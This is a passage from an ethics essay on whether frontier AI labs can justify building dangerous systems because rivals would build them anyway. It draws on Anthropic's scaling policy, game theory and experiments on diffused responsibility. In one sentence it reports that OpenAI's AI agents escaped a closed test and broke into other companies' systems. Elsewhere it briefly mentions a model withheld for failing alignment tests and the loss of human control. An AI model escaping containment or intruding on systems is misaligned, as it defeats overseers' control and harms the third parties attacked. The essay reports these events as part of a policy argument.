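Anthropic mostly makes these decisions itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development plans that follow from it. The officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report also needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. Anthropic must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what good its going ahead would do, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge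 when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks its own contribution is small.

These are real constraints, and the comparison with competitors is close to what an outsider would want from a company that cites its rivals. But Anthropic can redact the published version. If a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions leave readers unable to judge it, at least one outside reviewer must see a fuller version and comment publicly, though reviewers cannot stop a decision. Anthropic selects the reviewers with the Trust's approval and bars anyone with a financial interest in the company.

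METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, drawing on a great deal of private data. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it "could accelerate other AI developers." That may well be true, and a careful lab should worry about it, but any company with trade secrets could give the same reason. Even with this outside check, the public has to take the most important facts on trust.

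METR disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had crossed it. Well-informed people could therefore disagree about whether a condition held, even though it concerned only Anthropic's own progress. The conditions about rivals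 are harder to assess, because Anthropic would need to know what its competitors are building in private, and it concedes in the appendix that it will often lack this information.

The company can also change the conditions. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. In the July version, Anthropic revised the threshold so that it would not count as crossed if AI was speeding up research but overall progress stayed level or slowed for other reasons. A sensible argument for this is that the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself. But Anthropic made the change only months before it had to apply the threshold.

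### What the labs have held back

A lab can show that it is careful by giving something up, as Anthropic did in 2022. According to its *Core views on AI safety*, it trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the commercial race began without Anthropic. Anthropic's restraint is evidence that its founders would forgo an early lead. It also supports the replaceability defence, because it delayed the public release of such a product by little more than half a year.

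In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months, a period that presumably began before the announcement. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with added safeguards.

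People protecting software and banks had reason to be glad of the extra months. But the episode fits the replaceability defence badly. In its June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. If so, there was no substitute for that skill when Anthropic created it. The company responsibly handled a danger that would not otherwise have existed for some time. It could answer that the warning was valuable because others would have reached the same ability later, perhaps without considering who might misuse it.

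The most direct evidence is Amodei's announcement on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purpose was to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses any model that advances the frontier to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models.

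One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the announcement was safety-washing, since a company that had just finished a round of pretraining might spend the next weeks on other stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the statement as cover, somebody would probably expose it. Fourteen days is also a short wait, and a pause in releases leaves a company free to use its new models internally, where they can speed up its research.

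Suppose the delay is real. Anthropic then waited when nothing in its appendix obliged it to. Only a month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's share prospectus as meaning that it would not slow the frontier by itself. The delay also tests the reason it gave for dropping its absolute limit, that a careful developer who pauses may leave the world less safe. In the addition example, suppose a delay cuts the careful lab's chance of building the decisive system from 30% to 25%, but gives it time to lower its own risk from 10% to 9%:

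0.25 × 9% + 0.75 × 12% = 11.25%

That is lower than the 11.4% that would result if the lab hurried, even though no rival slows down. If the delay made the lab's system no safer, the total would rise to 11.5%. So a careful lab that gives up some of its lead does not necessarily make the world more dangerous, because the effect depends on how it uses the time.

### Whether rivals have become more careful

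Anthropic's best evidence that it has influenced others comes from published safety policies. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own in 2023, and that some companies have built filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. It believes the same principles informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, under which frontier developers have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

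A developer that discounts its harms because someone else would have caused them must also discount this good if it would have happened anyway. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so some of them would probably have done so without Anthropic's example. Legislators also copied the least demanding part of the policy. A company has to write and publish a framework, but whether it must ever stop depends mostly on what it has written, and Anthropic has since shown that a company can rewrite such a document.

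OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is more impressive. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that gives up a launch in the middle of a race makes a real sacrifice for safety. Anthropic's supporters may attribute this to the race to the top, but OpenAI has its own reasons not to sell a model that deceives its users, and no public evidence shows which reasons mattered.

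The episode also makes it harder to argue that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to keep the technology out of worse hands. Several of its founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders were careless. If OpenAI now withholds models that fail its tests, the gap between the two companies may be smaller than it was. The more a careful lab's example improves its rivals, the less it matters that the careful lab builds instead of them. In the displacement example, if the rival's risk falls from 12% to 10.5%, the careful lab needs to be 95% sure, rather than 83%, that the rival would build in its place. A lab could still say that its rivals would slip back without it, but that is a forecast, and the shelved model is some evidence against it.

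### Broken expectations and a faster race

Mikhail Samin argues in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025) that Anthropic has not behaved like the company its early supporters thought they were backing. Some of them understood from its leaders that it would not push the frontier of capabilities. It has since pushed the frontier repeatedly, most recently with the record-setting Claude Fable 5.2. Samin also objects to its lobbying. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to narrow SB 1047 and to remove the state's power to act before harm occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. The state later passed a less strict bill.

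Samin complains that Anthropic had been loosening its scaling policy well before the rewrite. Anthropic's own list of changes partly supports this. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, when it first activated its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring them to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and its reason for the second is fairly good. It argued that the threat at that level came from large numbers of people misusing the model, not from a few employees stealing it.

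Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, answered this kind of criticism in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, when the company dropped its absolute limit. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from hard commitments. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had specifically warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

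That means Anthropic did not break its written commitment, but it does less to support the safer-developer version of the argument. A lab influences its rivals, recruits idealistic staff and reassures legislators largely through what people expect it to do. If they thought Anthropic had bound itself, some of its good influence rested on a misunderstanding. Competitors who now understand the policy correctly will also learn that a lab can make its commitments depend on those of other labs.

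In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), Remmelt Ellen argues that Anthropic's founders had been speeding up the field for years while regarding themselves as cautious. At OpenAI, several of them led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and on the scaling laws that showed how reliably language models improve with more data and computing power. These results helped convince the industry that spending far more money would produce much better models. On this account, the founders did much to start the race, left to form a rival company when they lost confidence in OpenAI, and could then cite the race as their reason for building.

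Someone else would probably have found the scaling laws, since the necessary data and chips were becoming available to several large companies. But if the founders brought the discovery forward by a year or two, everyone working on safety had that much less time. Neither Ellen's history nor Anthropic can show how long the discovery would have taken without them. The history does give a reason to treat h, the haste that a careful lab adds, as more than a theoretical possibility, because safety-minded researchers seem to have added a good deal of it at least once.

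Carlsmith's tentative conclusion that Anthropic does more good than harm fits this evidence fairly well. Anthropic has given up revenue and time for safety, and its rivals have adopted some of its methods. It has also trained some of the most capable models in the world, and its rivals have had to keep up. In the addition example, less than one percentage point separated making the world safer from making it more dangerous. The result depends on the entry for haste, which is the only entry with no measurements behind it.

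## What happens when every developer uses the argument

A careful lab speeds up the race because its competitors respond to it, and many of them could use the lab's own argument to defend their response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each say that the other two would build the technology anyway. If each company continues because it expects the others to, they all continue, and each company's forecast comes true partly because the others acted on their own forecasts.

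A competing lab may be building mainly because of what it expects its competitors to do. George the chemist's rival, by contrast, wanted the laboratory job for his own reasons and would have taken it even if he had never heard of George. Suppose three companies would each gladly stop if they were sure that the other two would, but none of them says so. Each sees the others hiring engineers and ordering chips and concludes, correctly and on good evidence, that they will carry on. All three then keep building, although none of them wants that result. Parfit's set principle, which he abandoned, would blame them as a group. A simpler objection is that each company helped cause the others to keep building, which it now cites in its defence.

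Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make this complaint about an imaginary company called OpenMind. In 2080 it creates a conscious digital worker, Emma, by copying the workings of human brains into a computer. To make sure she is safe, it confines her, deceives her and repeatedly alters her mind. OpenMind could use the safer-developer version of the defence and say that if it took the time to treat Emma well, less ethical companies would reach the market first and treat their own digital workers worse. Bradley and Saad reply that this reasoning has "a perversely self-fulfilling character", because if every company acted on it, together they would create the competition that each of them fears. The competition would ease if they all ignored the reasoning, which would then no longer apply. They add that OpenMind, as the front runner, has a special burden to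 avoid contributing to such a race.

OpenMind certainly harms Emma, who is an AI, whereas a frontier developer imposes a risk on other people, but the reasoning is the same. Bradley and Saad rightly admit that their point may not be decisive, because a belief can be true even if people helped make it true by acting on it. A man who joins a bank run helps ruin the bank, but if everyone else is already in the queue, he will lose his savings by staying home. Whether he behaves badly depends on what he would have done if the others had stayed home.

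### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a simple model for each kind of developer. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other side does. The numbers below come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to present a view about countries that it then criticizes. Here they show only how each of two labs would rank the outcomes by its own standards, counting profit and influence as well as safety.

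| | **Lab B stops** | **Lab B continues** |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A stops** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 |
| **Lab A continues** | A: 4, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by stopping. A therefore does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. They end up with 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped.

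The replaceability defence justifies very little in this game. A says that it continues because B will, but A would also continue if B stopped, so B's conduct isn't really its reason. The table shows at most that stopping alone would leave A much worse off, which doesn't justify A's choice to the people it puts at risk. Promises don't help much either, because each lab gains by breaking its promise, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 3 points for continuing would be enough. If B stopped, A would then get 1 by continuing and 3 by stopping, and if B continued, A would get −1 by continuing and 0 by stopping.

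The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a deer only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the deer, but a hunter who waits for it while his partner chases a hare gets nothing.

Two labs can be in this position without any selfishness. Suppose, with invented figures, that both care only about avoiding a catastrophe, and that each believes its own system would carry a 10% risk and the other's 15%. If both stop, a 2% risk remains because someone else may build the technology. If both continue, each is equally likely to build the system that matters. The table gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe as each lab sees it:

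| | **Lab B stops** | **Lab B continues** |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A stops** | A: 98%, B: 98% | A: 85%, B: 90% |
| **Lab A continues** | A: 90%, B: 85% | A: 87.5%, B: 87.5% |

A should now do whatever B does. If B stops, A improves the odds from 90% to 98% by stopping too. If B continues, A improves them from 85% to 87.5% by continuing. Both labs prefer the outcome in which both stop, but they can get stuck in the one where both continue, each believing that it is protecting the world from the other. They can't both be right about which of them is safer, so each should be less sure of its figures.

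The defence is worth more here, because B's conduct really is A's reason for continuing. Its value depends on how likely B is to continue. If p is the probability that B stops, A should stop whenever the expected gain from stopping is larger than the expected loss:

8p > 2.5(1 − p)

Lab A should stop if p, the chance that lab B stops, is above about 24%, because stopping alone loses 2.5 percentage points and stopping together gains 8. If A's decision to stop would make B more likely to follow, an even smaller chance is enough.

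The table also leaves out the risk added by racing. If competition makes the two labs hurry, and this adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the risk, the figure for both continuing falls below 85%. A should then stop regardless of what B does, so the defence fails even if B is certain to continue.

A developer who says "I wish nobody were building this, but others will" is describing a stag hunt, in which each developer would stop if all the others did. Carlsmith describes the same situation when he accepts only this kind of justification for attempting superintelligence. A developer who would carry on even if everybody else stopped can't use this justification, though they may have another, such as the benefits of the technology.

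### Changing the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss countries rather than companies. They argue against the view that a country, usually the United States, serves its own interests by developing AGI before its rivals do. Supporters of this view think AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. On that assumption, countries face a prisoner's dilemma and should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond by revising the payoffs in two steps.

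They first reduce the value of the outcome in which both sides race from 2 to 1, because racing endangers the winner too. The leading country may lose control of its AGI, or its rival may start a war to stop it from building one. Criminals or would-be dictators may get hold of the technology. Societies may break down under rapid change, or gradually hand over power to AI systems because every competitor is doing so. Better alignment would directly address only the loss of control. The other dangers call for laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to build. Racing also leaves less time for alignment research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

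They then reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because a country that wins may not gain much of a lead. Its rival could steal the winning model, train its own on that model's outputs, or sabotage the winner's data centres.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the sense that it is no longer strictly dominant. With the revised payoffs, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not, and a country whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never does worse, so the slightest doubt about the rival favours it. The game becomes a stag hunt only if racing alone is at least slightly worse than mutual restraint. Their own arguments support that change, since a country racing alone could also lose control of what it builds. They also mention that human extinction might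 be much worse than a rival's victory. If it is bad enough, a country should hold back even when its rival races.

Their most useful point against the replaceability defence is that a rival's conduct isn't fixed. A country that races gives its opponent a reason to race, and may convince it that a mutual halt is impossible, so belief in a race becomes self-fulfilling. Writing in 2025, they doubted that the United States and China were racing yet, because governments were spending fairly little on frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers were giving their models away. They take no position on what to do about an opponent that would race whatever happens, because they don't think one exists.

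A year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still found no clear sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They warn that China may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. An American developer who cites China as the reason to hurry is therefore relying on a forecast, and repeating that forecast may help make it come true.

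This part of their case applies less well to American companies, which have plainly been competing for years. Nobody knows how many of these companies would leave the race if they thought the others would.

### Eight people and eight mice

Some experimental evidence exists on how people behave when someone else can make their restraint pointless. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. Each participant could take €10, in which case the experimenters would gas a healthy young mouse, or take nothing and let the mouse live for about two more years. Everyone watched a video of mice dying this way before choosing.

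Of the participants, 124 decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 were in groups of eight, whose members decided simultaneously about eight mice. Each person who chose the money received €10, and in a group, one such choice killed all eight mice. The money was chosen by 46.0% of those deciding alone and 58.6% of those in groups, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 25 if being in a group had no effect. Every group had at least one member who chose the money, so every group lost all its mice.

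Participants in the groups then estimated the chance that the other seven had all spared the mice, which is the only case in which their own choice mattered. The less decisive people thought they were, the more likely they were to have taken the money. Most of them still overestimated their influence. About a quarter put the chance above 35%, but when 58.6% of people choose the money, the chance that seven others all refuse it is:

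0.414⁷ ≈ 0.2%

Falk and colleagues explain the result with a rule that resembles Kagan's calculation about chickens. Someone who cares about consequences takes the money if €10 is worth more to her than the mice's lives times her chance of saving them. A woman who would give up €50 to save the eight mice takes the €10 once she thinks that chance is below 20%, because 0.2 × €50 is €10. Her choice lowers everyone else's chance of saving the mice. People who care slightly more than she does will also take the money if they expect this, which lowers the chance further and leads people who care still more to do the same. Falk and colleagues call this moral unravelling.

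The researchers used people's choices and beliefs to estimate that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. The estimate depends on assumptions about how concern for mice varies in the population, but it suggests that the replacement excuse did a great deal of harm. If 8.9% of people take the money, a group of eight has a 47% chance (0.911⁸) of containing nobody who does, yet none of the 16 groups in the experiment saved its mice.

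A more cautious reading is that the excuse made individuals behave somewhat worse but hardly changed what happened to the mice. Of the people deciding alone, 46% killed a single mouse. If people in groups had killed at the same rate, a group would still have had less than a 1% chance of saving its mice, because one person was enough to kill them all. The experiment can't show which reading is right, because nobody in it decided alone about eight mice.

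Of the people who saw no chance that their vote would be decisive, 17.9% still refused the money and voted to spare the mice. They may have thought, like Solzhenitsyn, that the killing should at least not happen through them, though a few may have misunderstood the rules.

Laboratories had bred the mice for research, found them unsuitable, and would normally have gassed them, as the participants learned afterwards. A participant who decided alone to kill a mouse might have said that it was going to die anyway. But it would have lived if she had chosen differently, and the replaceability defence depends on that comparison.

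### The charity version

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 481 new participants and a different choice. Each could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where the charity received €120 only if all eight people gave, 58.3% kept it. Every group had at least one person who kept the money, so the charity received nothing from the groups.

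The experimenters then ran a second round that participants had not expected. People deciding alone behaved almost exactly as before. In the groups, whose members had now learned that somebody had destroyed the donation, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. The unravelling account predicts this rise, since members now knew that their restraint was even less likely to matter than they had thought.

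In another 30 groups, people chose one after another, knowing what those before them had done. Those who chose first took the €10 43.3% of the time, about as often as people deciding alone. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, nearly everyone who came later took the money too. Only two of the 30 groups preserved the donation. In the second round, 76.7% of those who chose first took the money. Most of those who had tried to set an example had seen the donation destroyed anyway, and those who had been reluctant to be the first to take the money now had an excuse.

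Participants might have talked themselves into pessimism to justify keeping the money. To check this, the experimenters asked 87 outsiders, who had nothing to gain from either choice, to predict how the groups would behave. The outsiders' predictions were about the same as the participants' own. If anything, the participants were slightly more optimistic, so self-deception doesn't seem to explain the result.

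In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether people act more selfishly when somebody else can take the selfish option if they pass it up. People did when no social norm condemned the action, but when a shared norm classed it as immoral, the presence of a replacement made no clear difference. If that holds more widely, what engineers and investors think of building dangerous AI affects how much the excuse influences behavior. Most people already condemn contract killing, so a hit man can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would take the job. There is no settled norm about training a model that might be catastrophic, and each respected company that trains one makes a norm against it less likely to form.

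### From students to companies

The experiments show that people take a harmful option more readily when they think others will take it anyway, but not that frontier companies build AI for that reason. The students had a few minutes to decide, €10 at stake and no way to talk to one another. A company has years to decide, billions of dollars at stake, and a board, employees and customers who may object. It can also talk to its rivals, publish its intentions and ask for a law. Companies could do better than the students because communication often helps people cooperate, or worse because they have far more to gain from continuing.

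The rule that one person could kill all the mice fits the danger of a harmful model that anyone can download, because one release is enough. It fits the risk of extinction less well when each lab adds a separate risk, because a lab that stops then lowers the total risk even if the others continue.

Falk and colleagues also give examples of the excuse from outside the laboratory, in arms sales and corporate fraud. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by telling Parliament that if Britain withdrew, other Western countries would "happily supply arms with nothing like the same compunctions". His argument is the safer-developer version of the defence. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide the losses of the energy company Enron, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse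 it." He may well have been right on both points. These examples show that people in charge of large organisations reason this way, but not how much the reasoning influenced their actions.

### Rivals who would go on regardless

Some philosophers think that a developer should stop even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the other player were an exact copy of you, it would reason as you do and make the same choice, so you could expect 3 points if you stopped and only 2 if you continued. Competing labs are not exact copies, but they have similar staff who read the same research and face similar pressures. If q is the chance that the other lab makes the same choice as yours, stopping gives you an expected 3q points and continuing gives 2q + 4(1 − q), so stopping is better when q is above 80%. Other philosophers reject this reasoning because your choice doesn't cause your rival's, and a rival who has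 already decided won't change course because of what you do now.

Carlsmith takes the argument seriously, but when he explained his move to Anthropic, he denied that the argument required the company to shut down unilaterally. Some current and potential developers profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would continue whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic's restraint would not be evidence of theirs. He considered the idea that Anthropic should follow the policy these developers would adopt if they had better values, but found it less natural.

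Such people probably exist. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed worries about safety. They also quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which gives little reason to expect that he would agree to a halt. If one of these developers is as advanced as the leaders, the leaders' restraint might achieve very little.

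But a determined developer who is behind isn't a perfect substitute for the leaders. If they stopped, a follower who had been learning from them might reach dangerous capabilities many months later than they would have. Even a developer that wouldn't follow anyone's example still needs chips, investors and a government that lets it continue, and a joint halt by the leading companies could affect all of these. Rendall and colleagues see a lasting difficulty, though, because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

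Carlsmith's reply therefore gives a lab some reason not to stop alone, but it isn't an argument against stopping with others, which he favours. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even by itself, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

The reply also works only for rivals who are indifferent to what others do, and many people at the leading labs say they are not. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Their signatures don't commit their employers, and asking for tools is easier than using them. But Anthropic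 can hardly be certain that OpenAI would keep racing whatever others did when OpenAI's chief scientist signed the same request as Amodei.

### What the defence asks of its users

Developers who defend building frontier AI on the grounds that others would build it anyway must be ready to stop if the others stop. If building is permissible only because rivals would otherwise build, it is no longer permissible once they wouldn't. Anthropic partly accepts this in its scaling policy, which makes some promises to delay depend on how close and how careful its rivals are.

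They must also try to bring about such a halt. Suppose a surgeon operates with dirty instruments because the hospital has no clean ones and the patient will die without surgery. She may be justified the first time. If she is still using them a year later and has never asked for clean ones, she can't keep blaming the hospital. A developer that says only its rivals' conduct forces it to endanger everyone is in the surgeon's position. It has a strong reason to try to change that conduct, and talking to rivals or supporting a law that binds them is a very small burden compared with the harm it fears.

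A developer might object that it has no duty to attempt the impossible. If no agreement could ever work, its position would be like that of the surgeon whose hospital has no clean instruments to send. This would be a fair answer if serious attempts at an agreement had failed. Until someone makes those attempts, the objection is another self-fulfilling forecast, because an agreement will not happen if every company considers it hopeless.

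A company can easily meet this condition in words only, by announcing that it would stop if everyone else did while confident that they never will. The announcement is more credible if the company says what would count as the others stopping, lets outsiders check its own conduct, and does not lobby against rules that would bind its competitors as well as itself. By that standard, Anthropic's lobbying to narrow California's SB 1047 counts somewhat against it, though it viewed the amended bill more favorably.

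What a company has to do also depends on which game it is in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which tells each side whether the other is keeping an agreement, from enforcement, which makes breaking it costly. In a stag hunt, verification may be enough, because each lab wants to stop if the other does and only needs to be sure that it has. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that can see its rival has stopped will keep going to get ahead, so there must also be penalties. A company that wants verification but resists every penalty may sincerely believe it is in a stag hunt, but its rivals can't see its motives and have less reason to think so.

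A company that fails to meet the condition undermines its own excuse for building. Meeting it doesn't prove that building is right, because a company could still be raising the total risk while it campaigns tirelessly for a halt.

### The limits proposed in late 2026

The leading companies began to discuss such limits seriously in 2026. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already said that frontier labs should agree on shared safety principles, and raised the possibility that the whole field might slow down as AI systems came closer to improving themselves. On 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into at least two other companies'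 systems. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

In his June essay on AI policy, Amodei asked for binding rules. He compared powerful models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block a model's release. Anthropic promised substantial money to support the proposal. Supporting a law that would also bind its rivals is the kind of effort the condition requires. But a power to block releases doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous model and using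 it privately. Amodei thought then that stricter measures might soon be necessary but that it was too early to propose them. He went further in his November essay. Mowshowitz's list of that essay's principles for legislation includes a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely.

Pachocki made a more specific proposal in November. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each lab would adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to pass each limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. People often convert it into perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.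 Lower loss and perplexity generally mean a more capable model.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested Pachocki's measure as a yardstick. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

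If they mean this, they are in a stag hunt, because they prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence to one in which it escapes control. This differs notably from Altman's 2015 email, in which he concluded that almost certainly nobody could stop AI and turned to who should build it first. OpenAI also made the proposal somewhat more credible than a bare statement by publishing its own loss figures, which labs rarely share and which competitors could use to judge how far ahead it is.

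Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve in return, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he objected to using loss as a limit. He said loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. He also said that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

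These are good objections, and the stag hunt shows why they matter. Each lab will stop only if it trusts that the other has stopped. If a rival can stay below the limit on paper while making its models much more capable by other means, the measure won't provide that trust. But a company that wanted to avoid any limit could also raise such objections indefinitely, since every measure of capability has faults. Sincere critics can be distinguished from such a company by whether they help find a better measure and accept a limit based on it.

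Anthropic has done some of this work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things that companies could report, and gives Anthropic's own figures: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If these evaluators were free to report what they found, a rival could learn a good deal from them about whether Anthropic was keeping an agreement.

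By 4 December, both companies had given up some secrecy and said publicly that they wanted limits, but they had not announced one that would make either of them stop. A few days is too short to blame them for that. But the exchange changes how each can defend continuing. Anthropic can still cite Google, Meta or a Chinese lab as a reason to continue, but it can no longer cite OpenAI without first finding out whether OpenAI would keep to a limit that Anthropic also kept. OpenAI has to find out the same about Anthropic before citing it.

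## Whether a wrong remains for outsiders to prevent

Suppose a frontier developer's replaceability defence is sound. Its forecast about rivals is accurate, it has sincerely tried to bring about a joint halt, and it is permitted to build. A citizen, a donor or a government may still want to stop the developer.

What outsiders may do depends partly on whether anyone is doing wrong. A passer-by may grab a burglar who is climbing through a window, but not a locksmith whom the owner has asked to get in the same way. If the developer, like the locksmith, is doing nothing wrong, the people who obstruct it need a justification.

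### The most dangerous developer

The safer-developer version works only for a company that can point to a more dangerous one. Suppose four companies could each build the decisive system, with risks of catastrophe of 10%, 12%, 15% and 30% (invented figures). Each of the first three may be able to say that a more dangerous company would take its place. The fourth can't, because any of the others would be safer. If it builds the system, it raises the risk, so neither version of the defence applies to it. Two companies tied at 30% could each point to the other, but they would be using the equal-replacement version, which needs the doubtful principle that an act wrongs nobody unless it leaves someone worse off.

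The fourth company might have some other defence, such as the benefits of its products. If it has none, it would do wrong by building, and the other three companies' defence relies on its readiness to do so. In the case most favourable to the careful company, the fourth never builds because the careful one builds first. The wrong is then only a threat, but outsiders can still remove it. If a government shut down the three more dangerous companies, the careful one would have to justify its 10% risk against the much lower risk of nobody building. So if the defence succeeds, it gives outsiders a reason to deal with the worst developer first, and it may fail once they have.

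Each of the four companies may sincerely believe that it is the safest. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. If the company with the 30% risk believes that its risk is the lowest, it has at most an excuse, which doesn't make its act less wrong or less important to prevent.

### Wrongs by a group

If the developers are all equally dangerous, none can be blamed as the worst. Each might truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, even though together they could have prevented the harm by stopping.

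*Doing Wrong with Others* (Baum, 2025) discusses a small case of this kind from the philosopher David Estlund. Dr Slice can cut out a patient's tumour and Dr Patch can stitch up the wound. If both do their jobs, the patient lives. If only one does, he dies in agony, and if neither does, he dies with less pain. Both go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Slice can say that operating without Patch would only have made the death worse, and Patch can say the same about stitching without Slice. Estlund concludes that neither acted wrongly, though the patient died needlessly.

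In "Group Morality" (1987), Frank Jackson held that such cases puzzle us because we judge only what individuals do. Groups act too, and a group's action can be wrong even if no member's action is. On this view, the surgeons together did wrong by leaving the patient to die. Under Parfit's set principle, each surgeon would instead have been to blame for belonging to the pair. Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, quotes Jackson's remark that it would be quite wrong to think of such a case as "a natural misfortune, like a flood".

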